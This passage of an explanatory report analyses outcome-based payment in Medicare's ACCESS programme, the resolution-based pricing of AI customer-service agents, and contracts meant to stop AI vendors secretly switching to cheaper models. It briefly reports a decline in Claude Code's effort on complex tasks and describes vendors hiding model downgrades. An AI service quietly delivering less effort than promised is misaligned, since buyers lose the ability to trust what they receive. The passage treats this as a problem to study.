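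Small hospitals would have too few sepsis cases to measure any of this precisely. Mass General Brigham's two smallest hospitals had 102 Sepsis-3 cases between them during the silent test. If a model caught 60 percent of those, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way. Several small hospitals could pool their cases, or the contract could use results from a longer period.

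Paying the vendor for reducing deaths, much as Medicare's ACCESS programme pays for patients' results, would avoid some arguments about which alerts were correct. But deaths also depend on staffing and on how sick patients are when they arrive, so the vendor would gain or lose money because of things it does not control.

A simpler change would be for Epic's Honor Roll to pay hospitals for silently testing the sepsis model against an agreed definition of sepsis and publishing the results, good or bad, instead of for having the model. A hospital would then earn the same grant if it found that the model did not work and switched it off.

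## Medicare's ACCESS programme: payment that depends on patients' results

Since July 2026, Medicare, the US public health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities, has paid some care organisations partly according to whether their patients get healthier. The programme, ACCESS (Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions), is a voluntary ten-year test. Medicare withholds half of its payment for each patient until the year is over, and does so again if the patient stays for another year.

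### Who gets the money

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, designed ACCESS for technology-supported care. The *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications* describes two kinds of this care. In one, clinicians treat patients with the help of video visits, home monitors or AI. In the other, software delivers the treatment and a clinician supervises. For example, an organisation might treat back pain with AI-guided exercises, or lower blood pressure with a connected cuff, a diet app and remotely prescribed medicines.

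Medicare normally pays for each visit or service. Software can repeat a service at almost no cost, so CMS feared that paying for each one would increase spending. Sutton and Shiff (2025), both officials at the CMS centre that runs the ACCESS test, add in *Improving ACCESS to Technology-Supported Care with Outcome-Aligned Payments* that paying for results leaves clinicians free to choose whatever technology works.

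Medicare pays the care organisation, not the company that makes its software. According to O'Reilly's *CMS ACCESS Model launches in July*, some participants are themselves technology companies, including Headspace, Noom and Withings. These companies gain directly if better software makes their patients healthier. An outside AI vendor bears financial risk only if its contract with the care organisation requires it to.

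Suppose a vendor charges a care organisation $60 per patient per year for software that suggests changes in medication. The organisation has 1,000 patients and loses 20 percent of Medicare's payment because too few of them improve. The vendor still collects $60,000 if its fee is flat, but $12,000 less if the fee falls by the same percentage as Medicare's payment.

CMS planned a directory of tools for participants, but vendors certify their own products and CMS does not verify or endorse them, according to its *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions*.

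### How Medicare calculates the payment

CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* sets the annual amounts until the end of 2027.

| Track | Conditions | First year | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early cardio-kidney-metabolic | High blood pressure, or at least two of: abnormal cholesterol, excess weight, prediabetes | $360 | $180 |
| Cardio-kidney-metabolic | Diabetes, moderate chronic kidney disease, or disease caused by clogged arteries | $420 | $210 |
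| Musculoskeletal | Chronic pain in muscles, bones or joints | $180 | None |
| Behavioural health | Depression or anxiety | $180 | $90 |

Medicare pays 80 percent of these amounts and the patient pays 20 percent, although an organisation can waive the patient's share if it does so for everyone. For a patient with diabetes, Medicare's share of the $420 is $336, or $28 a month. The monthly payments stop once they reach half of Medicare's share. An organisation that files a claim every month therefore receives $28 a month for six months and nothing from Medicare for the next six. The other $168 depends on results. (ArentFox Schiff's *CMS ACCESS Model Update* instead describes the withhold as half of each monthly payment, which gives the same total but spreads the money over the whole year.)

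Every six months, CMS looks at the patients whose year has ended and calculates R, the share who met all their targets. The organisation earns

R / 0.50

of Medicare's payment, but never less than 50 percent or more than 100 percent. For an organisation with 1,000 patients in the $420 track, the results would be:

| Patients who met all targets | Share earned | Total from Medicare | Released from the withhold |
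|---|---|---|---|
| 550 | 100 percent | $336,000 | $168,000 |
| 400 | 80 percent | $268,800 | $100,800 |
| 250 | 50 percent | $168,000 | $0 |
| 100 | 50 percent | $168,000 | $0 |

CMS's *ACCESS for Primary Care Providers and Referring Clinicians* exaggerates when it tells doctors that these organisations are "primarily paid based on whether patients' health actually improves". An organisation that helped nobody could keep $168 per patient from Medicare and collect $84 from the patient, together 60 percent of the full amount. CMS can also remove such an organisation from the programme, which is a greater threat to it than losing the other 40 percent.

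The incentive is strongest for organisations a little below the threshold. If 400 of the 1,000 patients have met their targets, one more success earns the organisation $672, twice what Medicare pays for that patient's year. An extra success earns nothing if fewer than 250 patients, or at least 500, have already met their targets. CMS plans to raise the threshold the longer an organisation takes part, but it will stay at 50 percent for everyone through 2027.

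Small organisations can also miss the threshold by bad luck. If each patient has a 55 percent chance of success, an organisation with 40 patients has about a 21 percent chance of falling short. With 1,000 patients the chance is less than 0.1 percent.

### A new holdback every year

An ACCESS organisation has to earn its withheld money again each year, whereas the F-35 holdback ends when Lockheed finishes the software. In an organisation's second year of treating a patient with diabetes, Medicare withholds $84 of its $168 share of the payment. To earn that money, the organisation must keep the patient's measurements under control or improve them again from a new baseline. If an update made the organisation's software worse that year, enough patients might miss their targets that the organisation would lose money.

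The second-year incentive is only half as large, though, and organisations do not have to offer a second year. An organisation that doubts it can maintain a patient's improvement could collect the first year's money and refer the patient elsewhere.

The rules also weaken the incentive to maintain improvements within each year. An organisation can submit a patient's final blood pressure measurement up to 90 days before the year ends, and a success still counts if the patient's condition later worsens. For pain, depression and anxiety, it can submit the final measurement up to 180 days early. CMS originally planned to require measurements at the end of the year to make sure that improvements lasted.

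Early reporting also makes it easier to benefit from chance. A patient's systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, must fall below 130 or by at least 15 points. If a patient who usually averages 142 measures 154 at the start, the organisation needs a final measurement of 139, only three points below the patient's usual level. CMS requires each submission to average at least three readings from a cuff that transmits them automatically, which reduces the effect of chance and makes cheating harder. Fixing the date of the final measurement in advance, or averaging the last three months of readings, would reduce the effect of chance further.

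### Choosing easy patients

An organisation paid for results can earn more by treating people who are likely to improve. *Selection Incentives in a Performance-Based Contracting System* (Shen, 2003) found evidence of this in Maine, which began to tie funding for addiction treatment to performance in the early 1990s. The likelihood that a state-funded outpatient was among the most severe users then fell by 7 percent. It did not fall among patients covered by Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, whose treatment these contracts did not fund.

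Lu, Ma and Yuan (2003) also studied Maine, in *Risk Selection and Matching in Performance-Based Contracting*, and gave a more favourable explanation. A clinic that earns the same whatever the result may keep patients it is poorly equipped to treat, and paying for results gives it a reason to refer them. After the change, referrals increased and the intensity of treatment better matched the severity of patients' problems. Both studies could be right. A fall in the number of severe patients at outpatient clinics is good if those patients received more intensive treatment elsewhere, but bad if they received none. The difference matters for ACCESS, which will start to cover substance use disorders in April 2027.

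CMS has several safeguards against organisations selecting patients who are likely to do well. Because a patient can succeed by improving from their own baseline, someone who starts with a blood pressure of 160 needs to reach 145, not 130. Organisations must treat all of a patient's conditions within a track, cannot exclude a whole condition, and can drop patients only for a few reasons, such as a move out of the area. They usually receive the lower second-year rate for new patients who already meet every target. But in the two cardio-kidney-metabolic tracks, they receive the full rate for such a patient if another clinician referred the patient.

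The flat payment still makes some patients more profitable than others. According to McDermott+'s *Assessing ACCESS*, critics have raised this point and also criticised the strict reporting rules. A patient with only kidney disease has two targets, blood pressure and weight, while a patient with diabetes and high cholesterol has those and two more. If an organisation has an 80 percent chance of meeting each target, independently of the others, it can expect to meet all of them for 64 percent of the first kind of patient and 41 percent of the second, but it receives the same $420 for each.

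### Lost patients and shifted costs

An organisation cannot improve its success rate by losing touch with patients who are doing badly. People who leave the programme or stop responding remain in the calculation, and a patient with no final measurement counts as a failure. The rules may be weaker at the start. CMS removes a patient from the programme if the organisation does not submit baseline measurements within 60 days, so an organisation could let that deadline pass for a patient who looked difficult to treat.

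CMS also reduces payment if too many patients start similar treatment elsewhere. For example, a patient in an ACCESS programme for back pain might see an outside physiotherapist for a new assessment of the same pain. To avoid this reduction, an organisation needs at least 90 percent of its patients not to use such duplicate services. If only 80 percent meet this condition, the organisation earns 80/90, or 89 percent, of Medicare's payment. The reduction cannot exceed 25 percent. If the organisation also faces a penalty for poor results, CMS applies only the larger of the two. An organisation that loses 20 percent for poor results would not lose another 11 percent for duplicate services.

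The list of duplicate services is narrow and does not include hospital stays, so an organisation would lose no money under this rule if its advice put a patient in hospital. Medicare also pays for medicines separately, so the organisation could meet a patient's weight target by prescribing an expensive drug without bearing any of the cost.

### Average results and rare harms

A higher success rate does not necessarily mean safer care. The targets for blood pressure and blood sugar have no lower limits. A patient whose systolic pressure falls to 95 counts as a success even if low pressure makes them faint and break a hip, and very low blood sugar can also be dangerous. As in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the payment rewards what is easy to measure.

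Suppose an AI tool recommends doses for 1,000 patients, and 550 meet their targets. A fault in the tool seriously injures two of the remaining patients, who would otherwise have met theirs. Without the fault, the success rate would have been 55.2 percent instead of 55 percent, and the organisation would have earned the same amount. If its success rate were between 25 and 50 percent, the two injuries would cost it $1,344, far less than the harm and probably less than the cost of finding the fault.

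A severe injury might not count as a failure, because CMS excludes patients who become ineligible during the year from the success rate. Patients can become ineligible by developing severe heart failure or advanced kidney disease, or by entering a hospice. If the tool recommended a medicine that destroyed a patient's kidneys, CMS could exclude that patient.

ACCESS therefore relies on separate safety duties. Each organisation must have a physician as medical director and a written plan for identifying, reporting and dealing with safety problems. If a patient needs care beyond what the programme offers, the organisation must refer them to a suitable clinician and try to inform their usual doctor within ten days. CMS reviews insurance claims and clinical data for signs of overtreatment, among other things, and can audit organisations or remove them. Organisations treating heart, kidney and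 metabolic conditions must also submit blood pressure readings every quarter. They must submit these on time to keep billing and to have the patient count as a success, but CMS uses the values only for monitoring, audits and evaluation. The readings could show that a patient's blood pressure has fallen too far, which the final target would reward.

The patient's usual doctor provides another check. Medicare pays doctors $30 to review an organisation's update and act on it, and they can record that they disagree with a recommendation, according to CMS's *ACCESS Co-Management Payment (CMP) Billing Guidance*. But Medicare pays for this only once every four months per track, so a dangerous dose could harm the patient before anyone reviewed it.

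Some software in the programme may carry extra risk because regulators have not yet authorised it. Under a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) pilot called TEMPO, makers of certain digital health devices can supply them to ACCESS organisations before obtaining the authorisation they would normally need. The maker discusses with the FDA how it will limit risks and collect performance data, and patients must give additional consent. TEMPO could therefore give the maker a direct duty to watch for faults even if its contract with the care organisation pays a flat fee.

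The payment formula attaches no money to these duties, except for requiring the quarterly readings on time. A care organisation could tie payment to the other duties in its own contract with an AI vendor, for example by withholding part of the fee until an outside physician has reviewed a sample of recommendations and every reported injury. The vendor should lose the withheld money if it hides or ignores a fault, but not if it reports one, so that the contract does not punish honesty.

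### Participation and evidence so far

CMS had accepted more than 150 organisations by April 2026, most of which had not treated Medicare patients before, according to PALTmed (2026), a medical association. Nearly 200 were taking part when the programme launched in July. In September, *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that CMS would add tracks for heart failure, chronic lung disease, substance use disorders and stopping smoking. In November, CMS was sending patients letters about the programme, according to NCPA's *CMS is spreading the word on ACCESS* (2026).

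CMS does not appear to have published any results by early December 2026. The first patients will not finish their year until July 2027, so no organisation has yet earned or lost the withheld half of the payment. Monthly payments for patients enrolled in July 2026 will end around January 2027, which will test whether organisations can afford to wait for the rest.

Earlier research gives little reason to expect large improvements. *The Effects of Pay-for-Performance Programs on Health, Health Care Use, and Processes of Care* (Mendelson, Kondo and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 69 studies and found no clear evidence that pay-for-performance improves patients' health. *Effect of Pay for Performance on the Management and Outcomes of Hypertension in the United Kingdom* (Serumaga, Ross-Degnan and colleagues, 2011) studied about 470,000 patients after Britain began paying family doctors partly for controlling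 blood pressure. Care was already good or improving, and the payments had no detectable effect. *VBC Risk Is Outpacing Provider Readiness, CMS Must Act* (Barr, 2026) attributes some of the mixed results in US programmes to providers that lacked the necessary data and technology. Many ACCESS organisations specialise in technology, so they may do better.

ACCESS will be tested better than most of the other contracts that tie payment to performance. When people try to enrol, CMS randomly assigns about 10 percent of them to a control group, whose members cannot join for 12 months but keep their usual care. Evaluators can compare the two groups' health and total Medicare spending, including the cost of hospital stays and medicines that the payment formula leaves out. CMS has not announced when the first evaluation is due, but it plans to start publishing each organisation's results, adjusted for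 how ill its patients were, in winter 2028.

Even this evaluation could miss rare harms. Suppose 100,000 people try to enrol, and CMS assigns 10,000 of them to the control group. Ten people in the control group suffer a particular serious injury, compared with 135 of the 90,000 in the programme. The rate in the programme is 50 percent higher, which would mean 45 additional injuries if the programme caused the difference. But evaluators could not rule out chance, because if the true rate were 15 per 10,000 in both groups, the control group would still have ten or fewer injuries about 12 percent of the time. To find a software fault behind such injuries, someone would have to investigate individual cases and check what the software had recommended.

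## Paying AI services by result when the customer can leave at any time

Medicare's ACCESS programme counts a patient who stops responding as a failure, whereas vendors of AI customer-service agents usually count a customer who stops responding as a success. If someone asks an online shop's AI agent about a refund, gets an answer and doesn't reply, the vendor treats the case as resolved and bills the shop.

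### What counts as resolved

Fin, formerly Intercom, charges for a case if the person confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more, according to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*. It therefore charges when people leave in frustration, unless the agent detects this and passes them to a human. Fin can also charge after someone has asked for a human, if the shop has set the agent to collect details first and the person gives up before providing them. The rules differ slightly for shops that use Fin's agent with another company's help-desk software.

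If the user stops replying, Zendesk uses a language model to check whether the agent solved the problem, and charges only if the check passes. The listed price on Amazon's AWS Marketplace is $1.50 per case.

Salesforce started selling a Help Agent priced by result in July 2026, a month after agreeing to buy Fin for about $3.6 billion (Salesforce, 2026). The company promised no charge if a customer "walks away unhappy". But Prasad Raje, a senior product manager there, told Martin in *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options* that silence counts as a resolution after at least two turns of messages. When Martin asked about customers who close the browser tab and go to a competitor, Raje replied that Salesforce cannot see why they leave.

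| Vendor | Price per case | When silence counts as success | If the person comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin | $0.99 | After the agent's last answer, or after 24 hours with another company's help desk | Fin removes the charge if they return to the same conversation |
| Zendesk | $1.50 | After 72 hours, if the language model agrees | No second charge for the same problem within 72 hours |
| Salesforce | $2.00 | After two hours by text or ten minutes by phone | Only the original session counts |

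Summaries often make these rules sound stricter than they are. Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* wrongly states that Fin charges only when a customer confirms that the answer worked, and CX Foundation (2026) makes the same mistake about Salesforce.

Sierra, another vendor, has no standard definition of success or price list. It agrees on the criteria for payment with each business in advance and in most cases charges nothing if the agent fails or passes the case to a human, according to Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents*. A large business can therefore ask for a stricter test than silence, which a small shop can't do if it accepts a vendor's standard terms.

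A vendor has little reason to look for wrong answers if an answer counts as a success whenever the customer doesn't complain. Suppose 1,000 people contact a shop that pays its vendor $0.99 per resolved case. The AI agent answers 600 correctly, gives 200 a wrong answer and passes 200 to a human. Half of the people with wrong answers complain, and the other half leave. The vendor collects $693, including $99 for the 100 wrong answers that nobody challenged. It could earn another $99 by correcting the answers that people complain about, but nothing more by correcting the others. It would lose $99 if the agent passed those other 100 people to a human instead.

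Zendesk's check reduces this problem, because a model that reads the conversation can catch a reply that avoids the question. It could still miss a clear, confident answer that misstates the shop's refund policy. Zendesk also runs the check itself and earns money each time a conversation passes.

### Resolution rates and disputes

Vendors' own resolution rates are hard to interpret. When Salesforce launched the Help Agent, it reported that AI had resolved 70 percent of 4.3 million inquiries on its help site. Elsewhere, it puts the rate for the same site at more than 63 percent of five million conversations. The two figures may cover different periods or use different definitions.

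A rate can also rise when the agent has not improved. In May 2026 Zendesk began to count conversations that end in silence in its headline rate even if they fail its check, according to Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026). If 400 of 1,000 conversations pass the check and another 200 end in silence but fail it, the rate rises from 40 to 60 percent. The shop's bill stays the same, because Zendesk still charges only for the 400. But a shop that used the headline rate to decide whether to renew could wrongly conclude that the agent had improved.

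Customers have complained about what vendors count. In Zendesk's 2024 forum thread *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!*, one customer with an allowance of 210 resolutions a month reported about 1,300 in 30 days, many of them false. The customer expected to pay more than $10,000 extra a year for a bot that had not changed. Zendesk has since tightened its rules. In 2026 it also started listing every case it bills because, according to Zendesk (2026), customers wanted to know what it was counting.

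Salesforce offers transcripts to customers who dispute a bill. The transcripts can show whether Salesforce applied its billing rule correctly, but an answer can satisfy the rule and still be wrong. In *Salesforce takes a run at outcome-based Help Agent pricing*, Constellation Research expects "haggling over definitions" as more vendors charge by result.

### Switching to a cheaper model

A shop usually sees only the answers and cannot tell which model wrote them. Sierra uses 10 to 15 models in each turn of a conversation, according to ZenML's *Building production grade customer experience agents at enterprise scale*. A vendor can secretly send some requests to a cheaper model, and the shop cannot easily tell whether a bad answer came from the switch or from bad luck. This is moral hazard again, with the choice of model as the hidden effort. Researchers have begun to audit whether AI services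 deliver the model they advertise.

The usual ways of paying for AI don't discourage the switch. In *Teaming Up with AI*, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) argue that payment per token, a small unit of text, rewards long answers, while a flat subscription rewards cheap ones because the vendor keeps whatever it saves. Their example is a decline in the performance of Anthropic's Claude Code on complex engineering tasks. Its creator, Boris Cherny, said the decline happened because the model began to decide for itself how long to think and its default effort fell to a middle setting. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen see this as a gain for the provider at users' expense. That fits subscribers better than customers who pay per token, whose bills also fall when the model thinks for less time. The changes were also meant to make the product faster.

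Payment per result can make the better model worthwhile, but only if the price is high enough. Suppose a better model resolves 70 percent of cases and costs the vendor $0.20 per case, while a cheaper one resolves 60 percent and costs $0.05. At $0.99 per resolved case, the vendor earns about $0.49 per case with the better model and $0.54 with the cheaper one. At $2, it earns $1.20 and $1.15. If p and q are the success rates of the better and cheaper models, and c_H and c_L are their costs, the vendor prefers the better model when the price is above

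(c_H − c_L) / (p − q),

which here is $1.50.

### When the buyer stops after a success or a failure

That formula assumes that the agent's performance does not affect the number of cases. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) studies what happens when the buyer can leave after any task and the vendor does not know when the buyer will leave.

The main figures come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents. On a set of 50 software tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 solved 61 percent at an average cost of $27.03 per task, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 50 percent at $8.05. For a fixed number of tasks, the vendor would prefer Opus if the customer paid more than about $173 per success, which is the extra cost per task ($18.98) divided by the increase in success rate (0.11). Both models are old by late 2026 standards, but the same reasoning applies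 to newer ones.

Now suppose the buyer has one problem to solve, keeps asking until an attempt succeeds, and then leaves. If attempts are independent, a model with success rate p needs 1/p attempts on average, at a cost of c each, so its expected cost is c/p. This is $27.03 / 0.61, or about $44.30, for Opus and $8.05 / 0.50, or $16.10, for Sonnet. The vendor receives one payment with either model, so it earns about $28 more with Sonnet. Raising the price doesn't change this gap. At $1,000 per success, the vendor would earn about $956 with Opus and $984 with Sonnet.

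This may not matter if failed attempts don't harm the buyer. Sonnet takes an average of 2 attempts instead of 1.6, and a buyer who can recognise a correct answer may not mind the wait. It matters much more if a failed attempt deletes a file or a buyer mistakes a wrong answer for a right one.

Whether payment per success works with this kind of buyer also depends on the models. It still works if the ratio of the models' success rates, p/q, is at least the ratio of their costs, c_H/c_L. Opus and Sonnet don't meet this condition, since their ratios are 1.22 and 3.36. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both on high settings, do. Sonnet 4.5 solved 72 percent of the tasks at $9.28, while 3.7 Sonnet solved 54 percent at $7.78. The expected cost per success is therefore $12.89 for Sonnet 4.5 and $14.41 for 3.7 Sonnet, so the vendor would still choose the better model.

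Another contract pays only for an unbroken run of successes. If both sides know there will be exactly three tasks, this contract gives the vendor reason to use Opus at the lowest expected price to the buyer. Opus solves all three tasks 22.7 percent of the time, and the cheaper model 12.5 percent. Using Opus costs the vendor an extra $56.94, so the payment must be at least $56.94 divided by the 0.102 difference in success rates, or about $558. The buyer would pay about $127 on average, compared with $316 if it paid $173 for each success.

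If the buyer instead leaves at the first failure, the run is always broken when the contract ends, so the vendor never receives the payment. The vendor expects to spend about $69 ($27.03 / 0.39) with Opus and $16.10 with the cheaper model, so it uses the cheaper one.

Limiting the number of tasks doesn't necessarily help. Velasevic and colleagues give an example with at most two tasks, restated here in dollars. The better model succeeds 75 percent of the time and costs $10 per task, and the other succeeds 25 percent of the time and costs nothing. The contract pays $20 if there is one task and it succeeds, $40 if there are two and both succeed, and nothing otherwise. If the vendor knows how many tasks there will be, these payments give it no reason to use the worse model. But if the buyer requests a second task only when the first fails, the vendor expects to earn $2.50 with the better model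 and $5 with the other.

### Paying according to the evidence

Velasevic and colleagues' solution is to pay according to which model the results point to. They use the likelihood ratio, M, which compares how probable the results would be with each model:

M = P(results | cheaper model) / P(results | better model).

An M of 2 means the results are twice as likely with the cheaper model as with the better one, and an M of 0.5 means the reverse. For independent tasks, M starts at 1 and changes with each result. In the Opus example, a pass multiplies M by 0.50 / 0.61, or 0.82, and a failure by 0.50 / 0.39, or 1.28.

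Their main theorem says that the contract with the smallest possible maximum payment gives the vendor a fixed sum, B*, if M is at most 1 when the buyer leaves, and nothing otherwise:

payment = B* if M ≤ 1, and 0 if M > 1.

The sum must be large enough for whatever rule the buyer uses to decide when to leave. For a stopping rule τ, let C_H(τ) and C_L(τ) be the expected total costs of the better and cheaper models. Let D(τ) be the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of results. Then B* is the largest value, over all the stopping rules the contract allows, of

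(C_H(τ) − C_L(τ)) / D(τ),

or zero if that is never positive. A larger cost difference raises the payment because switching saves the vendor more. The payment also rises when the models' results are hard to tell apart, because a vendor that switches is then more likely to receive the payment anyway.

Suppose the buyer can leave after one, two or three tasks. Whether the vendor earns the payment depends on the results so far.

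| Tasks completed | Results that earn the payment | Results that earn nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass (M = 0.82) | Failure (1.28) |
| 2 | Two passes (0.67) | One pass (1.05), no passes (1.64) |
| 3 | Three passes (0.55), two passes (0.86) | One pass (1.35), no passes (2.11) |

The hardest buyer to satisfy leaves after two tasks if one passed and one failed, and otherwise stays for all three. With this buyer, the vendor expects to spend $68.23 on Opus or $20.13 on the cheaper model, a difference of $48.10. The vendor earns the payment only if the first two tasks pass, which happens 37.2 percent of the time with Opus and 25 percent with the cheaper model. The payment must therefore be at least $48.10 divided by the difference in probability, 0.1221, or about $394.

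| When the buyer leaves | Vendor's expected profit with Opus | With the cheaper model |
|---|---|---|
| After one task | $213 | $189 |
| At the first success, or after three tasks | $199 | $183 |
| At the first failure, or after three tasks | $93 | $84 |
| After two tasks if one passed and one failed, otherwise after three | $78 | $78 |

So $394 is enough to protect the buyer in both situations where the simpler contracts failed. If both sides knew there would be exactly three tasks, $351 would be enough, so the freedom to leave early raises the maximum payment by about 12 percent.

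The contract is expensive, though. A buyer who stayed for three tasks with an honest vendor would pay $261 on average for work that cost the vendor $81. Unless the tasks are very valuable, it might be cheaper to pay someone to verify which model the vendor is using.

### Protecting an honest vendor

Buyers can abuse the contract too, by leaving as soon as M rises above 1 in order to get free work. In the three-task example, a buyer who did this would pay nothing 63 percent of the time, even if the vendor used Opus throughout. The vendor would still make an average profit of $93, because the payments it did receive would be large, but its income would depend heavily on luck.

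The likelihood ratio has a property that helps here. When the vendor uses the better model, the average value of M after one task is

0.61 × 0.82 + 0.39 × 1.28 = 1,

allowing for rounding, and it remains 1 after any fixed number of tasks. Statisticians call a quantity an e-value if it is never negative and its average is at most 1 when the claim under test is true. An e-value works like the winnings from a $1 bet against the claim. If the claim is true, the bettor cannot expect to make a profit, so a large gain is evidence that the claim is false.

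This evidence stays valid however often the buyer checks it. If the buyer instead ran a separate test each month, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each time, it would have a 46 percent chance of wrongly accusing an honest vendor at least once in a year. By Ville's inequality, the probability that M ever reaches 1/α for an honest vendor is at most α. The probability that it ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 5 percent, even if the buyer checks after every task and leaves when it likes.

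A contract can protect the vendor by withholding payment only if M exceeds 1/α, rather than 1. But if the buyer can leave after one task, this cut-off cannot be raised far, because M cannot exceed 1.28 after one task. With a cut-off of 20, the vendor would be paid whatever happened on that task and would have no reason to use Opus. Even if the vendor kept using the cheaper model, M would take about 120 tasks on average to reach 20.

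A minimum commitment would help. In Velasevic and colleagues' theory, one step can be a single task or a month of work. Suppose the buyer commits to 300 tasks and pays if M is at most 1, which requires at least 167 passes. The vendor would reach this target about 97.5 percent of the time with Opus and about 3 percent with the cheaper model. A payment of about $6,000, or $20 per task, would then be enough to make Opus the better choice.

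But 300 tasks on Opus would cost the vendor about $8,100. The theorem ensures that the vendor prefers the better model, but not that it makes a profit. For the vendor to cover its costs, the buyer would have to add a flat fee of at least $2,200. This fee doesn't affect the choice of model because the vendor receives it whichever model it uses.

### What the experiments tested

Velasevic and colleagues' experiments are calculations. Some use invented numbers, and others use the leaderboard's success rates and costs. No vendor signed one of these contracts or changed its behaviour because of one.

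The contracts considered for Opus 4.1 and 3.7 Sonnet had a maximum of 25, 50, 100 or 200 tasks. The buyer's freedom to leave added more to the required payment when the maximum was higher, because the buyer had more ways to leave. Giving an honest vendor more protection also made the contract more expensive.

They also tested a way to audit a vendor without knowing how often the cheaper model succeeds. The vendor promises a success rate s₀, and the buyer keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each task the buyer multiplies the score by

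1 + λ(s₀ − s),

where s is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and λ is the size of the bet. If s₀ is 0.61 and λ is about 0.46, a pass multiplies the score by 0.82 and a failure by 1.28, exactly as with the likelihood ratio. Bets close to that size worked almost as well. The buyer can do this with only the results and the vendor's promise, but it still has to know both models' success rates and costs to calculate how much to pay.

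A contract that makes one cheaper model unprofitable may leave another attractive to the vendor. In an example with invented numbers, the contract did not reliably deter models that were both worse and more expensive than the one it was designed to deter. But with real models, a contract designed to make the vendor choose Claude Sonnet 4.5 over 3.7 Sonnet, both on the high setting, also deterred every other Claude model on the leaderboard.

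The success rates are uncertain because they come from only 50 tasks. The margin of error on the difference between two models is roughly 20 percentage points either way, if their results are independent, so the 11-point gap between Opus 4.1 and 3.7 Sonnet could easily be due to chance. A buyer who based a payment on that gap could pay far too little, or pay extra for a model that was no better.

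### What the results have to measure

A pay-by-result contract works only if the results measure what the buyer cares about. Escrow has the same limit, because holding the fee until delivery does not help a buyer who cannot tell whether the answer is right.

A contract that pays based only on whether people leave without complaining can fail this test completely. Suppose a better customer-service model answers correctly 80 percent of the time and a cheaper one 65 percent, but people leave without complaining 85 percent of the time with either. D is then zero, and Velasevic and colleagues' theorem implies that no payment under this contract, however large, can make the vendor use the more expensive model.

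Rare, serious failures create a different problem. Suppose a vendor could spend an extra $0.01 per case on checks that cut dangerous errors from 2 to 1 in every 10,000 cases. A contract that paid only for cases without a dangerous error would have to pay $0.01 / 0.0001, or $100, per case to make the checks worthwhile for the vendor.

The price is so high partly because Velasevic and colleagues' contracts never require the vendor to pay the buyer. A $100 penalty for each dangerous error would give the vendor the same incentive, but a vendor that made the checks would pay an average of only $0.01 per case. The penalty would have to be larger if the buyer missed some errors.

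The theory also assumes that the vendor chooses between options it already understands. But a vendor may not know that its model gives dangerous advice to people with a particular illness. Paying for good results can give it a reason to look, but only if those failures show up in the results. The contract doesn't reward a vendor that searches for a fault and finds none. Paying separately for testing, or waiving penalties for faults the vendor reports, would reward the search more directly.

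Velasevic and colleagues also assume the buyer can set the terms, and they leave out competition between vendors. A vendor that fears losing customers may use a better model even without the right contract. The buyer can also address the hidden choice directly by requiring notice of model changes, but it then needs a way to check that the vendor complies.

### When checking the answer costs money

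A more reliable measure of quality usually costs more. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe an experiment in which a buyer decides which answers to check. The provider can use GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini or GPT-4o, and the buyer wants GPT-4o, the most advanced of the three. The buyer can see the length of each answer for free. For a fee, it can also have GPT-4 Turbo answer the same question and then compare the two answers.

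Under the best contract, the buyer paid $0.03 for each answer of at least 250 tokens without checking it. The buyer checked every shorter answer and paid $0.47 if it compared well with GPT-4 Turbo's. This left the buyer 14 percent better off than under the best simpler contract, which paid only for length.

That result depends on the provider not adapting to the contract. The calculation used existing data to set a fixed probability that each model would write a long answer. A provider that knew the terms could tell a cheap model to write longer answers and collect $0.03 without any check. The data also came from models that are now several generations old. Still, a cheap signal can help a buyer decide where to spend money on checks, if the provider cannot easily manipulate it.

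A shop could similarly have a person check a random sample of its customer-service agent's conversations that end in silence. Checking one in 50 of these at $5 per check would cost an average of $0.10 per conversation. If a wrong answer costs the shop $3, the contract would need a penalty of $150 for each wrong answer found to make the vendor bear that cost on average. In the earlier example, 100 people left with a wrong answer and the vendor collected $99. The shop would find about two of those answers, so the vendor would expect to pay $300 in penalties and would do better to correct the answers or pass those people to a human.

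## Insured performance warranties for AI products

A small AI vendor can promise to pay for its model's mistakes and then lack the money when they happen. Munich Re, a German company that insures other insurers, has offered insurance for such promises since 2018, now under the name aiSure. The vendor guarantees its customer a measured level of performance, such as catching 98 percent of fraudulent payments. If the model does worse, the insurer covers what the vendor owes the customer. The insurer normally bears that loss itself, whereas a surety would try to recover the money from the vendor.

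*AI Insurance Takes a Step Toward Becoming a Market* (Banham, 2022) reports that the cover "found few takers" at first, but business grew enough for Munich Re to form a dedicated AI team in 2021.

### Who holds the policy

Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes three kinds of aiSure policy. The first, which is the only one that backs a warranty, pays what a vendor owes under its guarantee. The second insures a company against mistakes by the AI it uses, such as a carmaker's inspection model letting faulty cars through. The third covers lawsuits, for example over discrimination.

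In February 2026 Mosaic, a Bermuda-based insurer, began selling cover built on aiSure. AI vendors can buy up to 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars of cover, according to *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers* (Mixides, 2026). Mosaic writes the policies, and Munich Re supplies the technical expertise.

Armilla tests AI models and arranges cover from other insurers. It originally protected the customer directly. Under the terms in Armilla AI's *Armilla Launches Armilla Guaranteed*, a customer got its licence fee back if a model Armilla had verified missed its targets. Armilla now also advertises a policy that insures the vendor's own performance promise.

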